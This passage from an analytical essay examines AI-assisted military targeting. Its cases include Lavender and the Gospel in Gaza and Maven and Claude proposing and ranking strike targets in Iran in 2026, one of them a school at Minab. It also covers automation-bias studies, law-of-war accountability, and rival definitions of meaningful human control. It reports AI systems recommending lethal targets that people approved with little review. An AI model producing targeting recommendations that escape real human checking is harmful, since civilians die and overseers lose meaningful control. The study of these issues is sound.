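The most detailed public account of such attacks is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described a program, Lavender, that learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, the officers said, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

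According to these officers, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90% were right about a person's affiliation with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The program sometimes marked police, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who had been given a militant's old phone. When the army ran short of targets, B. said, it lowered the score required for an attack.

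The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejected this account. It told the *Guardian* that the system was "simply a database" for cross-checking intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and require officers to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike.

Some of this conflict may be between rules and practice, since directives can require a careful examination that officers under pressure cut to 20 seconds. The denial that any such predictive system exists is harder to reconcile with other evidence. +972 Magazine obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture by the commander of an Israeli military AI centre, who described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and he stressed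 that people made the final decisions. But he was talking about an operation in 2021, so the lecture doesn't confirm what the officers said about the later war. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems, although the evidence seems to point to speed being put ahead of accuracy.

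Israel also uses a system called the Gospel, or Habsora, which marks buildings instead of people. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* repeats a +972 report that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically". The 20 seconds and the 10% error rate apply only to Lavender. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) examined four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

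If the officers' figures are right, checking all 37,000 people would have taken one person about 206 hours. Reviewing each person for half an hour would have taken 18,500 hours, or 37 days for fifty analysts working ten hours a day. That is a lot of work, but possible for a large intelligence service. One of the officers said it was not worth investing the time in junior militants. The short review was therefore a decision about priorities, and the people who made it could have decided differently.

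B. also defended the system. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is close to Arkin's argument for robots. He added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Renic and Schwarz worry about this ease.

### A hypothetical classifier

An error rate of 10% among the people a program marks differs from a false-positive rate, which is the share of all civilians it marks by mistake. The difference matters a great deal when combatants are rare.

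Suppose a district has 10,000 residents, of whom 100 are combatants. A classifier has a sensitivity of 99%, so it flags 99 of the combatants and misses one. Its false-positive rate is 1%. There are 9,900 civilians, so it also flags 99 of them. The chance that a flagged person is a combatant is therefore:

99 ÷ (99 + 99) = 50%

The classifier is right about 99% of the residents, yet half of the people on its list are civilians. In a district with 1,000 combatants, the same program would flag 990 of them and 90 civilians, so about 92% of the people on the list would be combatants. A supplier could truthfully advertise the program as 99% accurate in both places. An officer can't tell how far to trust the list without knowing roughly how many combatants live in the district, which is often what the army is trying to find out.

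A reviewer who relies on the same data as the classifier will probably repeat its mistakes. If it flagged a man because he often phones a fighter, his phone records will look just as suspicious the second time. To discover that he is the fighter's brother, the reviewer needs other evidence, such as a source who knows the family or video of how he spends his days. Checking only that he is a man adds little. If the list held 99 combatants and about 100 civilians, that check would leave about 50 civilians on it, even if half the civilians were women and every combatant was a man.

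Suppose instead that a reviewer has good independent evidence, and correctly removes nine in ten of the flagged civilians but wrongly removes one in ten of the combatants. About 89 combatants and 10 civilians remain on the list. This is a great improvement, but about one in ten of those remaining is still a civilian. Even after a conscientious review, it isn't safe to treat everyone on the list as a proven combatant. The reviewer would also need to hear about mistakes afterwards, which again depends on someone visiting the site.

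### Iran in 2026

American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says that was ten times what was possible before the system existed. They had struck more than 13,000 targets by 8 April, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites press reports that the system, which included the language model Claude, proposed hundreds of targets, ranked them, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for strikes.

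A thousand targets in a day averages about one every 86 seconds. People may have had longer than that to consider each target, because many people work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before. The pace shows how much reviewing people had to do, but not how well they did it.

One of the first day's strikes hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A United Nations mission put the death toll at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but American media reported some of its findings. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), summarises them. The school site had once been a military facility, but satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019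 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

According to the same reports, some staff at the American command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about targets, but Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

Software may not have been the main cause of the Minab strike. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on outdated maps and databases, with no modern AI involved. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the Minab site, but the role of AI remains unresolved. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision. If so, the case shows that a final human decision offers little protection when the person deciding doesn't see the football pitch. *AI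 military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September.

The American command responded by tightening its procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI could help, because a program can compare thousands of old records with recent pictures faster than people can. But it could also give staff another reason to assume that a target without a warning beside it is safe to attack.

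### How readily people defer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. People may miss something because the machine did not flag it, or they may follow the machine's advice against other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, in which students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulator. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, but students whose aid failed to flag those events responded correctly to only 59%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the other instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

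Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested a task closer to targeting. They ran one experiment with 135 students and another with 423 people online. Participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall whether one of them was an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed, participants reversed their answer in about 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

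This is a large effect, but the task encouraged deference. Participants had to rely on a fading memory, could not look again, and did not know that the advice was random. Deferring to an adviser can be sensible for someone who is unsure. A drone operator, by contrast, may be able to zoom in, ask a colleague or wait.

Deference to AI also varies with how much people know about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them revise their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were most prone to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory army course might therefore increase over-reliance if it gives operators confidence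 in the software but little experience of its failures.

These two 2024 studies show that people defer easily to machines, but they can't be used to estimate any army's error rate because neither tested trained crews in a real command post. There, tiredness and fear of missing an attacker might make people defer more, while training and knowing that lives are at stake might make them defer less.

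### Helping people to disagree

Other experiments suggest that designers can reduce the problem. Agudo and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI. Its mistakes misled people more when they saw its answer before forming their own. This suggests that an operator should record a judgement about the truck before seeing the score of 87. But Holbrook's participants also answered first and still deferred to the robot, so answering first is not enough when someone has little evidence for their answer.

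In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making 199 people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as making them wait for it or ask for it. These reduced blind acceptance more than explaining the suggestion did. People liked the most effective designs least, so an army that chooses interfaces by operator satisfaction may reject the ones that best prevent blind acceptance.

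Accountability itself may reduce errors. In a second flight-simulator study, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer errors of both kinds. If the result carries over to war, analysts may make better judgements when their army asks them to explain their mistakes, whereas asking only how many targets they produced trains them to trust the list.

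Training has a mixed record. In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found automation bias in experts as well as beginners and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Practice with a machine that sometimes fails seems to help more than being told about failures. After the Patriot accidents, US Army researchers planned a series of training tests to give crews more control, but according to Bode and Watts, the tests did not go as intended and changed little.

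More time helps only if people can use it to find something out, and waiting can keep a weapon from firing in time. After the two shootdowns in 2003, Patriot crews had to get permission from an air force controller before firing. Bode and Watts quote an assessment that this took Patriot "out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask first. People have much longer to check a building that has stood in the same place for years, and at Minab the picture that would have mattered was eight years old.

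## Can the existing law of war find someone to hold to account?

A chain of mistakes like the one American media reported after the Minab strike can kill more than a hundred people without anyone committing a crime. War crimes generally require intention, or at least conscious acceptance of a risk, and someone who trusts an old database or a misleading score usually has neither. But the law of war also places duties on planners, commanders and governments, and a government can break its obligations even if no individual has committed a crime. In the strike on the farm, a lawyer could examine the liability of the operator, commander, developer and state.

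### Whom the treaty addresses

*Additional Protocol I of 1977*, in the ICRC's edition, assigns some duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution to states and others to individuals, and it does not specify who bears the rest.

| Provision | What it requires | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | The state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts it |
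| Article 48 | Distinguish civilians from combatants at all times | The parties to the conflict |
| Article 51 | No attacks on civilians, no indiscriminate attacks, no excessive civilian harm | Nobody in particular |
| Article 57(2)(a) | Verify targets, choose weapons that minimise civilian harm, refrain from disproportionate attacks | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" |
| Article 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if the target proves to be civilian or the harm excessive | Nobody in particular |

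Even if a rule doesn't specify who must follow it, it still binds the parties to the conflict, and they can obey it only through the people who serve them. Article 43 therefore requires armed forces to have a responsible command and a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war.

In the farm example, the operator decided on the attack and the brigade commander helped plan it by choosing the software and setting the forty-second limit, so both had to do everything feasible to verify the target. The engineers are a harder case because their threshold of 80 determined which vehicles the operator saw, but they did not plan an attack on this truck. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a report by the ICRC and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, applies the duties to a weapon's users, meaning the people who plan, decide on and carry out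 attacks. On that reading, the duties cover the missile crew but not the engineers.

Automation can also leave nobody to perform a legal duty. Forces must cancel an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian, a rule that works only if someone is watching. A drone pilot who saw the pipes while the missile was in the air might still have diverted it. If an autonomous weapon had been searching for launchers out of radio contact, nobody would have seen the pipes.

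The Protocol does not bind every army as a treaty. According to Cliffipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025, but the United States and Iran had signed without ratifying and Israel had not signed. The basic rules on attack still bind those states as customary law, but lawyers disagree about whether the duty to review new weapons is also customary law.

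### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

The military lawyer who reviewed the farm software under Article 36 could have asked how often it mistook farm equipment for launchers, which would have been the most useful question. But the duty to review belongs to the state, so a poor review is a breach by the state and does not make the lawyer a criminal.

The Protocol does not specify how a state should carry out a review, and the ICRC's *Review of new weapons* reports that only a few countries are known to have set up formal procedures. The article covers any new "means or method of warfare", and the way an army selects targets is arguably part of how it fights, but a state might deny that its targeting software needs a review because the software only recommends targets. Even a careful review of the software could have missed the forty-second limit if the commander set it afterwards, because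 the lawyer would have assessed a different configuration from the one the brigade used.

### What the operator knew

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people under a treaty, the Rome Statute, whose rules on when someone is guilty are reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law*. The court can try only natural persons, not software, suppliers or armies. Zamani (2025) notes in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* that the debate over regulating autonomous weapons has renewed interest in individual criminal responsibility.

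To convict the operator of attacking civilians, a prosecutor would have to prove that the operator meant to attack the people in the truck and knew that they were civilians. Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The operator meant to destroy the truck but believed it was a rocket launcher. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it negates the mental element of the crime, and the article does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so even a careless operator might go free.

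Automation makes the prosecutor's task harder because it supplies evidence of an honest mistake. A score of 87 gave the operator a reason, even if a bad one, to believe the truck was a launcher. In other cases the system's records could help the prosecution. If they showed that the operator had enlarged the image until the pipes were clearly recognisable and then approved the strike, the defence of mistake would be hard to believe.

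Some courts have not required proof of knowledge. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for certain war crimes. An operator would be reckless if they realised that the truck might belong to a farmer, accepted that possibility and approved the strike anyway. Article 30 of the Rome Statute does not mention recklessness, so a national court that applied the broader standard might convict someone the ICC would acquit. Neither standard covers an operator who never thought of farm equipment.

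### What the commander should have known

A prosecutor could charge the brigade commander with ordering a crime, but would again have to prove intent and knowledge. If the commander had read the warning that the software confused farm equipment with launchers, they would have known that it would sometimes be wrong, but not that it was wrong about this truck.

That defence becomes weaker as the number of strikes grows. Suppose one in ten of the vehicles that operators approve is civilian. Any single target is probably lawful, but a commander who orders fifty strikes should expect about five to hit civilian vehicles. If the errors are independent, the chance that all fifty targets are lawful is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent. A prosecutor could argue that the commander was aware that civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the commander wanted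 every missile to hit a launcher, and that the crime consists of directing an attack at civilians, not of running a campaign in which some attacks will go wrong.

Article 28 offers a different route, known as command responsibility. It makes military commanders guilty of their subordinates' crimes if the prosecutor proves that:

1. forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime;
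2. the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or were about to;
3. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it for investigation; and
4. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

The words "should have known" help the prosecution because they can cover a commander who negligently failed to find out about a crime. But the farm case fails on the first condition. The operator made an honest mistake and software cannot commit a crime, so there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The court would never consider whether the commander should have known that forty seconds was too short. If the operator had knowingly approved strikes on civilian trucks, Article 28 could apply, and the targeting records might be evidence of what the commander knew.

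Heyns suggested in his 2013 report that the rules on command responsibility might need amending to cover autonomous weapons. An amended rule could treat the machine as the subordinate and punish commanders who should have known that it would kill civilians. This would effectively make negligence a war crime for one kind of weapon. A court would then have to explain why carelessly sending a drone was a crime when carelessly shelling the same farm was not. Punishing all negligence would remove that difference, but lethal accidents are so common in war that a great many commanders would be war criminals. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *War Torts*, warns that the proposed legal fixes could undermine the rules they are supposed to strengthen.

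An army can also punish carelessness without charging anyone with a war crime. American military law, for example, makes it a crime to kill someone through culpable negligence. But the armed forces themselves decide whether to bring such charges, and the US Navy brought none against the crew of the *Vincennes*.

### What the developer intended

Article 25 of the Rome Statute punishes people who assist a crime, including by providing the means for it, only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The engineers wanted the system to find rocket launchers. Even an executive who hid the warning about farm equipment presumably wanted to sell software, not to help anyone kill farmers. There must also be a crime to assist, and the operator committed none. If an engineer had deliberately programmed the system to mark farmers' trucks as launchers, the case would be much simpler, because the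 engineer would have used the software and an innocent operator to kill civilians.

A civil claim against the supplier would not require a criminal purpose. The Future of Life Institute reports that Volvo and some other large companies intend to accept strict liability for self-driving cars, which means paying for accidental harm without proof of fault. This gives manufacturers a reason to make their cars safe. Asaro told the institute that "you don't really have liability in war". He said the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product, unlike a victim it had wrongly targeted.

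After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, relatives of some passengers sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In the 1992 case Koohi v. United States, an American appeals court dismissed their claims because US law preserves the government's immunity for its forces' combat activities in wartime. The court extended that protection to the contractors. As a result, no court considered whether the Aegis displays were badly designed.

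### Why separate knowledge does not make a guilty mind

Criminal law can deal with people who act together. Article 25 covers those who commit a crime jointly, order it, assist it or contribute to a group with a common criminal purpose. These rules work for three bank robbers because each has a guilty mind. The people behind the farm strike also had a common purpose, but it was lawful because they meant to destroy rocket launchers.

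Suppose an executive knew that the software mistook pipes for launch tubes, an analyst knew that farmers were moving pipes that week, and the operator knew that a missile was about to hit a flatbed truck. Anyone who knew all three facts and let the strike go ahead would have accepted a grave risk of killing farmers. But each of them knew only one, and a criminal court cannot combine their knowledge into one guilty mind.

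There is a good reason for this restriction. Prison and the label of war criminal are penalties for personal wrongdoing, and it would be unjust to impose them on the operator for what the executive knew. But dividing a task among more people and programs can make an army harder to prosecute, whether or not the army intends this.

### When the state is responsible

To hold a state responsible, a claimant generally has to show that the conduct was attributable to the state and broke one of its international obligations. The claimant does not have to prove that anyone had a guilty mind, unless the obligation requires it. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation "if the case demands". A tribunal could therefore consider the acceptance of the supplier's tests, the legal review,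 the time limit and the operator's approval together, as one state's failure to take feasible precautions. The executives and contract workers were not in the armed forces, but the state would still be responsible for relying on their work without checking it.

State responsibility suits joint action much better than a search for one guilty person. It does not prevent a prosecution, since the Rome Statute leaves the responsibility of states unaffected. But the claimant has to prove a breach. If everyone involved took every feasible precaution, the strike was a lawful mistake and the state owes no reparation. To show otherwise, the farming family would need the test results, the brigade's orders and a record of what the operator saw, and the army holds all of these.

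The family would also struggle to find a court. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, and only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Courts in one country generally cannot judge what another country's armed forces did in a war. The family would therefore depend on its own government to bring the claim, and a government negotiating peace may have other priorities. In 1989, Iran sued the United States over the airliner. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court ruled on whether the attack was lawful, and the settlement included the payment to the families.

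### Paying without a crime

Crootof proposes a separate kind of liability, under which a state would have to pay for the harm an autonomous weapon causes even if no individual was guilty of a crime. *War Torts* describes autonomous weapons that might sink a cruise ship, destroy a village or bring down a passenger jet without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. Criminal law is meant for deliberate wrongs, while tort law, the part of civil law that requires people to pay for injuries they cause, also covers unintended ones. Crootof points out that the Industrial Revolution encouraged modern tort law to develop, and thinks autonomous weapons could do the same for international "war torts".

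Crootof (2022), in a later article also called *War Torts*, extends the idea beyond autonomous weapons. International law gives civilians no individual remedy for their wartime losses, and nobody is liable for harm that was lawful and unintended. Under a scheme that covered such harm, the farming family could claim even if the brigade had taken every feasible precaution. They also would not have to prove that the weapon was autonomous. A scheme limited to autonomous weapons would exclude them because an operator approved the strike.

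An army that had to pay for its mistakes would have a reason to find out how often its software was wrong. But a rich state might treat the payments as a small cost of fighting as it pleased. Compensation can also replace an explanation, as it largely did for the families of the airliner's passengers. States would also have to agree to the scheme first, and those that carry out the most strikes would probably pay the most, so they would have the least reason to join. These are reasons to use war torts alongside prosecutions, as Crootof proposes.

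### Judgement that nobody can program

Criminal courts assume that a person made a judgement they can examine. In *Double Elevation*, the international lawyer Ioannis Kalpouzos (2020) argues that automation weakens this assumption and that some lawyers are making the problem worse. He sees military technology as an attempt to rise above both the enemy and the soldier's own failings. Aircraft and drones put distance between an army and the people it attacks, while automation is meant to remove soldiers' fear, anger and bad judgement.

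Kalpouzos criticises lawyers who ask only whether a machine could comply with the rules, because this turns law into a specification for engineers to meet. He notes that Michael Schmitt and a co-author have expressed distinction, proportionality and precautions as mathematical formulae, although they warn against treating targeting as a mechanical calculation. In Kalpouzos's view, some legal judgements would lose their meaning if written as formulae. Two officers may disagree about whether ten civilian deaths are excessive for destroying one launcher, even if they agree on every fact and on what "excessive" means. An engineer who put a number into the program would be taking a side.

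He also argues that individual criminal liability makes sense only if soldiers keep their sense of humanity in war, an assumption he admits is a kind of fiction. If operators learn to apply a program's output without thinking, keeping them "in the loop" does not preserve their judgement. He fears people will then become the killer robots that campaigners want to ban.

Part of this argument is out of date. Kalpouzos relies on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that human understanding depends on having a body, needs and a culture, and that nobody could write all this into a program. From this, Kalpouzos concluded in 2020 that artificial intelligence had not got beyond mechanical tasks and never could, but it since has. His legal point can still hold, because even an excellent program would leave open who should take responsibility for deciding how many deaths are too many.

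A more practical objection is that his view gives a court little to enforce. Kalpouzos does not think a ban or regulation will cure the problem, and he mainly asks lawyers to defend the role of judgement. But a commander can also appeal to judgement as a defence, by insisting that no outsider could weigh the deaths as someone in battle had to. A fixed minimum time for reviewing a target might have saved the farming family, though it would be the kind of crude rule that Kalpouzos distrusts.

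### Weapons that the debate overlooks

Emily Jones, another international lawyer, thinks attempts at regulation start from a false picture of humans and machines. In *A Posthuman-Xenofeminist Analysis of the Discourse on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Jones (2018) criticises the habit of treating autonomous weapons as exceptional. She wants lawyers to examine how people delegate killing to a much wider range of technologies. She draws on feminist posthumanism, which questions the idea that humans are separate from machines and rank above them.

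Jones developed the argument in a later book, which the legal scholar Fleur Johns reviewed for Völkerrechtsblog. If lawyers assume that humans and machines are naturally separable, they will try to stop machines from acting alone. But people and machines already make life-and-death decisions together. Jones's examples include the Patriot system and soldiers who take performance-enhancing drugs or wear devices that locate gunfire. A government can promise never to let machines act alone while it continues to develop such combinations, and she accuses Britain of doing this.

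The farm software is a good example of what she means. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered it, because an operator approved every target.

Johns finds the argument persuasive but objects that it makes international law seem new to these systems, when commercial law, military alliances and the rules on using force already help companies develop and sell them. Reformers might therefore achieve more by changing those laws than by adding new ones. Johns also thinks that Jones treats posthuman theory as a tool for a scholar to use, which brings back the hierarchy between humans and things that the theory questions.

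Jones's criticism applies better to the negotiations over new weapons than to the law of war as a whole. The Patriot crews had the same duty to verify their targets as a soldier with a rifle, regardless of how their role compared with the machine's. Her alternative is also hard to turn into rules. She argues that the distinction between civil and military technology becomes impossible to maintain, but a regulator has to decide which products a rule covers. A court likewise has to separate people from their equipment to name a defendant, even if it accepts that the two acted together.

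### Deliberation or lawful results?

If the law of war required only lawful results, an army could do without human deliberation once its weapons were good enough. Boulanin and colleagues found that experts at a 2019 workshop in Stockholm disagreed about whether the law requires more. Some thought that technology was the only limit, and that users would need less control during an attack as weapons became more sophisticated. Others thought that the rules themselves require the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make judgements about values and context, however good the weapon is.

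The British military lawyer William Boothby is close to the technological view. Kalpouzos quotes him advising diplomats in 2015 that it would be a mistake to ban a technology that might one day obey the law more reliably than people do. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said in 2019 that human control should not be "an end in itself". The ICRC and Kalpouzos hold that the law requires human judgement. So do Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who argue that armed forces have a duty to exercise discretion and that autonomous weapons are therefore unlawful. Shany and Shereshevsky instead defend the freedom to spare a lawful target.

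The text of Article 57 does not support the view that only results matter. An operator who approved every truck as a target without looking would break the duty to verify targets, even if each truck turned out to carry rockets. Proportionality also depends on what the attacker expected, so someone must have formed an expectation.

But the article does not require a person to consider each target separately or at the last moment. Its duties apply to "an attack", and lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. Boulanin and colleagues think it begins when someone activates the weapon, because anyone nearby who fits its target profile is then in danger. On that reading, a commander could deliberate once and release a weapon that struck several times. If a new attack began whenever the weapon selected a target, it would be much harder to say who had decided on it.

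Existing law therefore requires some human deliberation but does not set a minimum amount. The amount of verification it requires depends on what is feasible. Forty seconds might be enough if launchers moved too quickly to allow more, but not if the commander chose the limit only to get through more targets. Even under a justified limit, an operator who was unsure whether the people in the truck were civilians had to presume that they were and reject the target.

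## Would a requirement of meaningful human control keep people deciding?

The law of war sets no minimum for how much people must deliberate. The best-known proposal for setting one is a requirement of meaningful human control, which would oblige armed forces to give people more than nominal control over a weapon's use of force. Campaigners, the ICRC and many governments support the idea but disagree about what counts as control. An operator who has forty seconds and one still image to decide with could satisfy some versions of the rule.

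### A phrase from a campaign group

A small British campaign group called Article 36, after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It asked governments to require such control over every individual attack. In a later briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained that this demand rested on two judgements. The first is that a machine should not apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a button just because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, does not have control either, and the word "meaningful" was supposed to exclude this case.

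The phrase "meaningful human control" was useful to diplomats because governments that could not agree on what made a weapon autonomous could still discuss how much control people should keep over it, and nobody needed technical training to follow the discussion. The phrase was also vague enough for governments with opposing aims to accept. But a government could endorse it without changing any of its weapons, so scholars tried to define it more precisely.

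### Four accounts of control

In 2015 Michael Horowitz, who later tested automation bias with Kahn, and Paul Scharre started from the control that soldiers have over existing weapons. At least 30 countries already had defensive systems that could fire under human supervision without waiting for approval. Horowitz and Scharre warned against judging new weapons by an ideal of control that soldiers never had. They proposed three components:

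- the people using the weapon make informed, conscious decisions about its use;
- they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that their action is lawful;
- engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its users, so that they can control it effectively.

None of these requires a person to choose or approve a particular target.

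The British roboticist Noel Sharkey (not Amanda Sharkey, who wrote about dignity) asks instead what the person does before each attack. He distinguishes five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target and then starts the attack.
2. A program lists possible targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
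5. A program selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

Sharkey prefers level 1. He could accept level 2 if the person has the time and information to deliberate and may reject every target on the list. He rejects level 3 because people tend to accept what a machine proposes, and level 4 because a short deadline makes that tendency worse. The operator in the farm example was at level 3.

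In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a philosophical account of meaningful human control with two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use it and to the relevant facts around it. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in the design or use to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

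The strike on the farm fails the tracking condition because nothing in the arrangement responded to the irrigation pipes, even though the commander had a strong reason not to kill farmers. It is less clear whether the strike meets the tracing condition. An executive who had hidden the warning might satisfy that condition, but the operator, who knew nothing about the fault, would not.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher, think no single level of control suits every weapon. In their view, a person in control has three tasks: to catch the machine's mistakes before it attacks civilians, to remain someone a court could hold responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. They use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale, with levels 1 and 2 as the default. States could agree on exceptions, depending on what the weapon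 attacks, where it operates and how it works.

For example, a veto might be enough for a weapon that only defends a base against incoming missiles. In a desert or on the high seas, where there are no civilians, human approval (level 3) might be enough even if the targets were people. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as learning or a long search, would be reasons for more control. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5 unless the limits on time and space are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the targets.

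Some armed forces have already made such distinctions. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile searched for vehicles by itself inside an area its operator marked out. This did not fit the rules for using force in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

### One munition and four verdicts

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to circle over an area of 40 by 40 kilometres for up to six hours and dive at any radar whose signal matches the enemy's air defences. Israel's Harpy NG works in much the same way and can stay in the air for up to nine hours. Suppose also that the munition never mistakes a civilian radar for a military one, its crew is well trained, and the commander has checked that no known radar stands near civilians. In the fifth hour, the enemy drives a mobile radar into a village and switches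 it on beside a clinic.

The army could arrange the munition's use in several ways, and the four accounts judge them differently.

| Arrangement | Horowitz and Scharre | Sharkey | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No radio link after launch | Passes only if the commander had good reason to trust the information for six hours | Fails (level 5) | Fails tracking | Fails |
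| An operator has 15 seconds to veto each attack | Probably the same | Fails (level 4) | Probably fails tracking | Fails, because the weapon is not defensive |
| The munition circles until an operator with live video and several minutes approves | Passes | Fails (level 3) | Passes | Fails unless states have agreed on an exception |
| No radio link, but the software reliably breaks off near civilians | Passes | Fails (level 5) | Passes if someone who understands the weapon can answer for it | Fails |

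The bottom row shows the deepest disagreement. Nobody considers the radar or the people around it after the launch, but the munition still meets the conditions of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because it responds to the clinic as its commander would have wanted and the commander can answer for the result. Their account suits someone who wants weapons to act on human reasons, but it would not satisfy Asaro, who thinks a person must consider the lives at stake in every use of force.

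Sharkey's scale seems too strict about the arrangement with live video. That operator could see the clinic, ask a colleague and refuse, which is more than someone at level 2 could do with a minute to choose from fifty targets. Sharkey adds conditions about time and information for this reason, but then control depends more on those conditions than on the levels. A treaty that adopted only the levels would be easy to check but could leave operators without enough time or information to decide.

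Horowitz and Scharre's verdict on the munition without a radio link depends on how much the commander had to know. An army could argue that the commander knew enough, because nobody can predict where an enemy will park a mobile radar. A critic could answer that because the radars can move, nobody could vouch for what would be near them over a six-hour period.

### The separate human

In 2024, Jens Hälterlein and Jutta Weber, who wrote with Suchman about human and machine autonomy, criticised the requirement for assuming that the human is separate from the machine and controls it from outside. Amoore makes a similar objection.

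Elke Schwarz had made a related argument in 2021. Weapons that use artificial intelligence work at a speed and scale that people struggle to follow, and their screens show operators a world already sorted into possible targets. She doubts that an operator in such a system can exercise the moral agency that meaningful human control presupposes. An arrangement may then meet the requirement even though the person present has little left to judge.

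A rule that a person must approve every target would have changed nothing on the farm, because a person already did. It could have made matters worse by letting the army cite that approval to an investigator as evidence of human control. The officers in Gaza who described checking targets for 20 seconds also made approval sound like a formality.

This is a strong objection to Sharkey's scale if an inspector applies the levels without his conditions, because the scale divides tasks between a person and a program as if each would do the same work in any arrangement. It is weaker against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who treat designers, users and machines as parts of one system and ask what the whole system responds to. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want weapons to give operators information they can understand, and armies to teach operators how the weapons fail.

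A person can rely on the machine and still have control, just as a doctor can rely on a scanner and still exercise judgement. The critics are right that a person's presence at a desk doesn't prove control. An inspector has to ask what that person could find out, and what would have happened if they had said no.

### Putting limits on the whole arrangement

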